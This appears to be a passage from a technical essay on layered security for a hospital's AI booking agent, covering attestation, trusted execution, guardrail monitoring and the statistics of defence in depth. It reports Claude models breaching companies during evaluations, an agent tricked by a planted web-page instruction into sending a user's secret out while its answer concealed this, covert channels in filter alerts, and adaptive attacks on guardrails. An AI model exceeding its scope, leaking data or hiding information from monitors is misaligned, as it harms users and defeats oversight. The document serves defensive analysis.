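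One wrong setting can make other precautions useless. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes them to a misconfigured test environment.

Attackers can also use a failure in one layer to meet the conditions for an attack on another. Banerjee and colleagues point out that combined attacks therefore need weaker starting assumptions than each attack alone. They give the example of an injected prompt that leads to altered weights.

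Some dependencies in the table are also circular. Trusted execution relies on governance for its reference values, and governance relies on trusted execution for some of its evidence. If a thief uses a stolen approval key to add a malicious image to the approved list, the chips correctly report that image, the gateway finds it on the list, and the auditor sees a valid report. The hospital needs a check from outside this loop, such as a copy of the approved list that the auditor keeps and compares with the one in use.

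### Binding the signed model to the machine

In step 5, the hospital relies on the developer's signature, which covers the model's files, and the attestation report, which covers the software that the protected machine loaded at startup. The weights usually arrive later, as data, so the startup record doesn't include them. An attacker who controlled the cloud storage could supply another model, and the machine would still produce a genuine report with all the expected values. Unless the loading program checks the weights or the report includes their digest, the hospital has no proof that the signed model is the one answering.

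Binding means connecting the two pieces of evidence so that neither is valid for a different model or machine. Attestation reports have a field that the software inside the TEE can fill in. The approved image can include a program that computes the digest of the loaded weights and writes into this field

D = H(h_M ‖ pk ‖ n),

where h_M is the model's digest, pk is the public key for sending letters to the machine, and n is a fresh random number from the gateway. The machine sends h_M and pk along with the report. The gateway then checks that:

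1. the chip's signature on the report is valid;
2. the startup record matches an approved image;
3. h_M is the digest of an approved model;
4. D matches the value the gateway computes for itself.

The third check depends on the second, because a malicious image could write the approved digest into the field while running something else. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report, and the public key ensures the letter goes to the machine the report describes.

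A simpler method is to put the expected digest in the image and have the loading program stop if the weights don't match. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a TEE that aborts in this way, so that users know they are talking to the model that achieved a particular test score. But every new model then needs a new image, and so a new reference value. Encrypting the weights also gives some binding, since a file the hospital did not encrypt should fail to decrypt, although an attacker could still put back an older version encrypted with the same key.

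### What PAL\*M can prove

The gateway's four checks show which model the machine loaded. To prove that this model wrote a particular answer, the hospital also needs evidence about the computation. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces this evidence on an Intel CPU with TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

PAL\*M runs an operation inside the TEE, computes digests of its inputs and outputs, and has the chip sign them. For a single answer, the claim is

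r = M(T(q)),

where q is the question, T is the tokenizer, M is the model and r is the answer. The signed evidence contains h(q), h(T), h(M) and h(r), together with the GPU's own report. If a patient complained about a booking, the hospital could use this evidence to show an auditor that the approved model had produced that summary from that letter. The auditor would not need to see the weights.

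A hash of a private value can reveal that value unless the text is hard to guess or the hash includes a secret random value. If an answer is always either "urgent" or "routine" and the hash includes no such secret, an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hashes of private values as revealing nothing about them, which is true only when one of those two conditions is met.

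PAL\*M can also certify fine-tuning and quantization, after which the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever quantizes the model can present evidence that the new file came from weights with the signed digest. The hospital would not have to repeat the quantization, but it would have to trust the chips that signed the evidence. It could link certificates in a chain from the original model, through tuning and quantization, to one answer.

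The table gives times for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model of about 15 gigabytes. Both columns come from a machine with TDX on, so they don't show how much time the TEE itself adds.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantization | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
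| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| A single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but their own results are slightly worse. They divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M, which gives an overhead of 11.4% for the chat session and 66% for the single prompt. Dividing by the time without PAL\*M, as in the table, gives increases of 13% and 198%.

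Hashing the model accounts for almost all the extra time needed to produce answers, and took about 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 for fifty. If the hospital hashed the weights once a day and processed 500 letters, hashing would add about 0.05 seconds per letter. Getting a separate signed report for each letter would add about 0.75 seconds more, which is acceptable for bookings.

The evidence depends on the hardware that produces it. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to verify their protocol, but the proof assumes that the CPU, Intel's TDX software and the GPU work correctly. It also excludes physical attacks, and someone who extracted a signing key, as in TEE.fail, could forge PAL\*M's certificates. If the approved model contains a backdoor, PAL\*M will still issue a valid certificate for its harmful answer.

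### The gap between a check and a use

A check applies only to the moment it runs. If the hospital's loading program hashes the weights on disk and the inference engine then reads the file again, an attacker who controls the disk can swap the file in between. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The loading program can avoid it by copying the file into protected memory, hashing that copy and passing it to the engine.

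Once the weights are loaded, the hospital depends on the TEE to keep them unchanged. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest in every later attestation. This saves a lot of time, but it is sound only if nobody can write to that memory. Eclypsium's demonstration did so on a machine without such protection. Kliukovkin also warns that when only the model server restarts, KServe skips the download step and reuses the files without checking them again.

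The same gap affects the machine's software. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes evidence of what software a device has installed from evidence of what it later computes, and ordinary attestation provides only the first. In an example from *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a Kubernetes administrator may be allowed to open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. The administrator can then read data in the machine, even though it passed attestation when it started and the report remains genuine.

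In their design, a module in the virtual machine's operating system measures the running AI application. A separate service releases the decryption keys only if the virtual machine passes attestation and the application matches the customer's policy. The virtual machine's image disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. On an H200 GPU, this added no measurable delay compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The hospital would need something similar if the cloud company managed Kubernetes for it.

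Training data presents a harder case, because a large dataset may not fit in memory. The training program then reads records from the disk in random order, and an attacker could show it different records from the ones an earlier check saw. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod p,

where dᵢ is the record at position i and p is a large prime number. The product is the same in any order, so random reading doesn't affect it. If an attacker swaps two records, their position numbers no longer match and the product changes. Each record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. That is negligible in fine-tuning, but it made a simple preprocessing job take 60% longer. The hospital's old letters would probably fit in memory, where one ordinary hash is enough.

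The gap also appears in step 6, even without an attacker. The enforcement point finds that Tuesday at 10:00 is free, and the policy engine allows the booking. Before the booking goes through, a clerk gives the slot to a caller. The rule "book only free slots" held when the engine checked it, but not when the agent acted. The booking system has to check that the slot is free and book it in a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

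Repeating a check shortens the gap but does not close it. If the gateway requests a new report every hour, an attacker can go unnoticed for up to an hour, and may never be detected if they restore the original state before the next report.

### Lower layers also depend on higher ones

Even the hardware layer depends on governance, because a chip can only report digests, and someone has to decide which ones are acceptable. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) makes this point about encrypted connections that include attestation. They identify the software at the other end, but the application's owner still has to define which software and models to approve, which at the hospital is a governance decision.

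To decide well whether to trust the software, the hospital needs to know what it does. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's Private AI Compute because its code is closed and outsiders have no program file to inspect. A matching digest then shows only that the customer is using the version Google approved.

The guardrail depends on the registry because its classifier is also a model. The classifier's weights need a signature, an approval and a place in the attestation report, just like the main model's. The hospital can easily overlook this if the guardrail comes as part of a product. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent's guardrail code in a TEE and attested to it, but the code sent its queries to Llama Guard 3 hosted on an outside service. The attestation report therefore covered the guardrail code but not the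 classifier's weights.

Defensive agents can help to keep the firmware current, but every patch changes its digest. If the cloud company's agent installs an urgent update overnight, the hospital's gateway will receive an unknown value in the morning and stop sending letters. The two organisations therefore need to agree that the hospital approves the new value first, the agent then installs the patch, and the hospital withdraws the old value once all the machines have changed. The agent should not be able to approve values itself, because an attacker who took control of it could then install malicious firmware and make the attestation check accept it.

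Under a rule from NVIDIA, risk signals may reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. This limits the harm when an unreliable layer passes its output to a reliable one. If the guardrail flags a letter as suspicious, the policy engine can require a clerk's approval. If it classifies the letter as harmless, the agent still gets only its normal permissions. A guardrail error can therefore cause a delay or leave the normal limits in place, but it can't remove them.

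### When protecting data blinds the monitor

Some layers conflict even when each works as intended. The most important conflict is between confidentiality and monitoring. A TEE that hides the letters from a dishonest cloud administrator also hides them from the company's security team and from engineers trying to find out why the model gives bad answers.

The conflict is sharper for companies that sell access to powerful models, because they want to detect customers who misuse the models. A single request may reveal little. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. To connect them, a person or an automated system has to keep the earlier requests.

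Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing for customers whose data it promises not to keep. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The customer sees the full alert and can share more in an appeal.

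Such a signal reveals little about any one request. If there were 8 categories and 4 levels of severity, one alert would carry at most log₂(8 × 4) = 5 bits. But a dishonest filter could encode other information in its alerts, and a thousand of them could carry 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, which is enough for a short medical summary. Customers therefore need to know what the filter does as well as the format of its output. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how customers could verify this. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, proposes attestation among other tools and names appeals, incidents and software updates as open problems.

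A filter can run in three places, and each gives a different party access to the text.

| Where the filter runs | Who can read the text | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the operator's ordinary servers | The operator | Staff can investigate and compare customers | The customer loses its protection from the operator |
| Inside the TEE | Nobody outside, if the filter is honest | The filter can use the model's internal activations | Staff can't easily examine its mistakes |
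| On the customer's own machine | The customer | The customer can investigate every alert | A dishonest customer can switch it off |

Jin and colleagues measured the second option. Running the agent and guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud made each step 25% to 38% slower, and each signed report added a tenth of a second. The guardrail detected only 54% of unsafe content in their tests, so a valid signed report showed that the guardrail had run but did not guarantee safe output. They also had to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly, so this setup would not satisfy a hospital that wanted protection from Amazon.

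Their approach creates another conflict, between verification and secrecy. Users can check the guardrail because its code is public, but a malicious developer can study the same code and find inputs that get past it. Keeping the code secret would make that harder, but users would then have to trust whoever had inspected it.

The hospital's choice is easier than OpenAI's because the hospital has no reason to evade its own filter. It can run a classifier on its gateway, where its staff are allowed to read the letters anyway, and keep the alerts in its own log. A probe has to run beside the model, inside the TEE, but it can send its score back to the gateway over the encrypted connection. The cloud company still sees nothing, and the hospital can monitor almost as much as it could without the TEE.

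The agent also has to send some data out of the TEE, and the TEE does not control where that data goes. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose that user data should leave only after the system has recorded the disclosure. Their system, CORDE, sends the exact content, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a second TEE, and releases the data only when the ledger confirms the entry. The ledger numbers each user's entries, so the user can see if one is missing.

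Attestation alone would not stop a dishonest operator from running two ledgers, recording disclosures in one and showing users the other, because both would run the approved software. To bind the machine handling users' data to a single ledger, CORDE gives each ledger its own key, and users check that the machine reports the same key as the ledger they read.

In a demonstration with invented data, a web page with a planted instruction made an agent send a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer mentioned only a café's opening hours, but the ledger showed what it had sent. A second agent inside the TEE then examined the conversation and reported the cause but left out the secret, so the operator could diagnose the failure without reading the user's data.

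CORDE raised the average time per task from 153.7 to 154.3 seconds, or 0.44%, over 723 test tasks with frequent calls to outside tools. The model completed only 13% of the tasks with or without CORDE, so the test is better evidence about delay than about useful work. Each entry took about 43 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for one booking per letter.

CORDE records disclosures without checking whether they are appropriate. Shiina and colleagues also assume that an operator will avoid tricks such as hiding data in a code, because the entry would remain as evidence. If a planted sentence made the hospital's agent send a letter to a stranger, the ledger might reveal it the next day. To stop the letter from leaving, the hospital would still need a rule that limits the agent to approved recipients.

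## Whether more layers give more security

A rule that limits the agent to approved recipients would add another barrier against a planted sentence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends this use of multiple barriers, called defence in depth, for general-purpose AI. It connects the approach with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents. In this model, each barrier is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes, so harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

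### The argument, premise by premise

The case for defence in depth has three premises:

1. Each barrier misses some attacks.
2. An attack succeeds only if every barrier misses it.
3. The misses are independent, so an attack that has passed one barrier is no more likely than any other to pass the next.

If the barriers' miss rates are p₁ to pₙ, the chance that an attack succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

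Three barriers that each miss 10% of attacks would let through 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion. Ten techniques are enough for that result, so if the premises held, mediocre parts could make a nearly perfect defence.

A barrier helps only if it can act on the attack. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with detection rates that they chose. In their model, an instruction hidden in a document succeeds 80% of the time against a language model alone. A filter on the user's request lowers that only to 76%, because it doesn't check the document. An output filter lowers it to 42%, and a quarantined model without tools lowers it to 4.2%. Neither filter helps against a user who asks for a document they have no right to see, while a permission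 check on the document cuts success from 100% to 2%. Similarly, ten text filters at the hospital would be no better than one against a letter that falsely claims urgency.

Independence is harder to satisfy. Suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three barriers through a shared weakness, and that each barrier still misses 10% overall. Each must then miss a share q of the other attacks, where 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, so q is about 8.2%. If c is the share of attacks that defeat every barrier, the chance of success is

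P = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%.

This is about 20 times the 0.1% that multiplication gave, but testing each of the three barriers separately would give the same results in both cases. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness lowers the figure only to 2.00%, while adding one that also misses 10% but doesn't share the weakness lowers it to 0.21%.

### Foundations, repeated attempts and false alarms

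When layers are foundations, each additional one is another thing that can fail. The hospital's check on its rented machine needs sound chips, correct reference values and a working verifier. If each fails independently 2% of the time, the guarantee fails

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

of the time. Suppose such a failure disables three barriers that would otherwise let through 0.1% of attacks. The overall success rate is then about 6.0%, and a fourth barrier hardly changes it. Halving the failure rate of each foundation brings it down to 3.1%.

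Attackers can also try again. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success, tried 1,000 times independently, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A fixed rule would give the same result if an identical letter were sent 1,000 times, so the attempts have to differ. If the barriers share the weakness described above, 48 varied attempts give a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Once attackers find the weakness, they can use it every time until someone repairs it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random when they depend on how a system is built. This criticism applies even more strongly to security, because attackers look for the holes that line up.

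False alarms accumulate as well. If three filters each wrongly stop 1% of harmless letters, and do so independently, together they stop

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%.

With 500 letters a day, the hospital would have about 15 false alarms instead of five. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, three filters with a false-alarm rate of 5% each had a combined rate of 14.3%. The total is lower if the filters flag the same harmless letters. Similar filters therefore tend to produce fewer false alarms than different ones, but they also add less protection.

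### Multiplying estimates

Patil applies the product rule to CivicShield, the design for government chatbots. For an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, the estimated miss rates are 30% for a filter on meaning, 15% for a check on the course of the conversation, 20% for anomaly detection and 5% for human reviewers. Multiplying them gives an estimated combined miss rate of 0.045%.

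Patil accepts that the layers may fail together and gives adjusted figures of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for increasing levels of correlation. The 8.2% figure is impossible with these estimates, because every successful attack must get past the human reviewers, who miss 5%. The combined rate therefore can't exceed 5%, however strong the correlation. Patil's own formula gives about 4.3% for the highest level of correlation.

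Patil also claims an upper limit on the combined miss rate, based on how much information the layers share. For two identical filters that each miss 10% of attacks, the limit is about 1.1%. But identical filters miss the same attacks, so the true combined rate is 10%.

Patil's simulated filters caught every gradual attack but missed many attacks of other kinds. So even if multiplying the layers' miss rates gave the correct combined rate for one kind of attack, that figure would be a poor guide to the others.

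Darapaneni and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also multiply, but they treat the result as a starting point and list three ways in which independence fails. A judge model may share the blind spots of the model it checks if both are from the same family. Input and output filters may both fail on the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin letters. And if an attacker breaks through the boundary between a quarantined model and a privileged one, the two layers become one. Their paper doesn't quantify these effects. Doing so would require running the same attacks through several layers and counting how many pass them all.

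### Rules and judges on the same actions

For two layers that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation

P = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With miss rates of 10% and no correlation, 1% of attacks pass both layers. If ρ is 0.43, 4.9% do.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation for checks on the actions of AI agents. The test set included 560 actions that a check should block. The five layers were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges.

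| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected to pass both if independent | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The product rule works well for the rules and the judge but badly for the two judges. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

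where P is the share of actions that passed every layer and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The pair of judges in the table is worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge about 2.1. All four judges together are worth fewer than two.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges, each pair still counted as only 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

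A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the share of actions the rule layer missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of the actions that groups of three judges had missed, even though it missed 85.7% of all actions on its own.

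Yang's test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but that does not establish that they are independent. All three collections of actions came from the project that built the rule layer. On 558 dangerous commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between full dependence and independence. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

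### Seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed used attacks that adapted to the defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model they chose because it is easy to attack. The safeguards included text filters, probes, a cautionary system prompt and a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify harmful content. They tested 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects.

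| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model made no measurable difference to security, though so few attacks succeeded in either case that the test could have missed a small gain. The safeguards also made the system much less useful to ordinary users. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the full stack refused 398. With Llama 2, a more cautious model, the full stack stopped every attack but also refused every harmless request in the matched set.

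Testing the safeguards separately did not predict how they would behave together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six weaker safeguards one at a time, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of them, but 57% got through when they attacked the six as a single system. The full stack of seven also refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so the others receive different inputs than they did when tested alone.

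### Why different layers miss the same attacks

Layers can fail together without sharing a fault, simply because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose two filters work independently, and each misses 5% of ordinary attacks but 55% of difficult ones. If one attack in ten is difficult, each filter misses 10% overall. Together they miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.3%,

more than three times the 1% that the product rule predicts.

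Alotaibi and Ahmed found evidence of this effect. They ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards, and successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the apparent shared weakness in the safeguards therefore came from the requests, some of which the model readily answered whatever the defence.

Similar designers also make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

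Language models make correlated errors in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical figure between people is 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 doesn't carry over to guardrails, because forecasting is different from filtering, but it shows that models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so choosing a different developer may help somewhat, even though Yang saw little benefit. *Correlated Errors* also found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

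A common-cause failure happens when one fault or attack defeats several layers at once. The hospital can look for common causes by checking what its layers share.

| Shared item | What could fail together | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | A faulty update from NVIDIA could affect the GPU, its attestation and the security software on the network processor | Enforce the booking rules on a machine with another company's hardware and software |
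| One base model | The agent and a judge built on the same model could both obey a hidden sentence | Pair the judge with fixed rules or a person |
| One administrator account | An intruder could switch off the gateway's filter, rewrite the policy and erase the log | Use separate accounts, and keep a copy of the log elsewhere |
| One signing key | A thief could approve a poisoned model, a poisoned filter and a malicious system image | Require a second signature from another department |

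The administrator account and the signing key are probably the cheapest to fix, because the hospital can separate them without buying another product. Separating them reduces c in the earlier formula, which adding more similar filters cannot do.

### A few strong controls or many different ones

Supporters of a few strong controls share Baracaldo's preference for hard enforcement wherever possible. Every additional layer also needs updates and credentials, and can give an intruder another way in, as the network processor did in Eclypsium's demonstration. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support this view, since one good safeguard provided nearly all the protection and the other six mostly inconvenienced harmless users.

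Supporters of using many different controls reply that a control may be strong only against the attacks its owner has tested. The guard model that let through 3% of attacks let 19% through when Alotaibi and Ahmed used another method with about a thirtieth of the search budget. Yang's rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in familiar areas but 52.9% in cloud and software-delivery systems, which the rules weren't written to cover. In both cases, a different kind of control might have caught some of what the main one missed.

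A person is one such control. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that people and AI systems make different kinds of error, so even a moderately accurate AI check can help. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system independently finds 70%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. This calculation again assumes independence. A clerk who sees that the filter has marked a letter "harmless" may read it less carefully, so the hospital should hide the filter's label until the clerk has decided.

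The evidence suggests that combining different kinds of layers improves security much more than adding layers of the same kind. Yang's best results came from combining fixed rules with a language model, while adding more judges helped little. Baracaldo also accepts such combinations. For example, a system can remove private information by using an exact pattern for social security numbers together with a looser method that catches variations.

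Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 of the hospital's letters is an attack, or about 18 a year, and that three filters share the 2% weakness. A fourth filter with the same weakness would stop about one more attack per century, while a fourth control without it would stop about one more every three years. If either wrongly flagged 1% of harmless letters, it would also add nearly 1,800 false alarms a year. Stopping one more attack every three years might not justify that many false alarms if the attacker only wants an earlier appointment, but it could if the attack would expose thousands of patient records.

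The hospital can state most of its limits on bookings exactly, so it should start with well-protected keys, separate administrator accounts and a rule that the agent can't bypass. One filter on incoming letters is a sensible addition because it works differently from the rule. After that, the hospital should have a clerk check urgent claims rather than add a second language model.

Whatever the hospital chooses, it should test the assembled system with both fixed attacks and attacks adapted to that system. The 3/n rule for false alarms also applies here. To claim that fewer than 0.1% of a given kind of attack get through, the hospital would need to run about 3,000 independent test attacks of that kind, and none could succeed.
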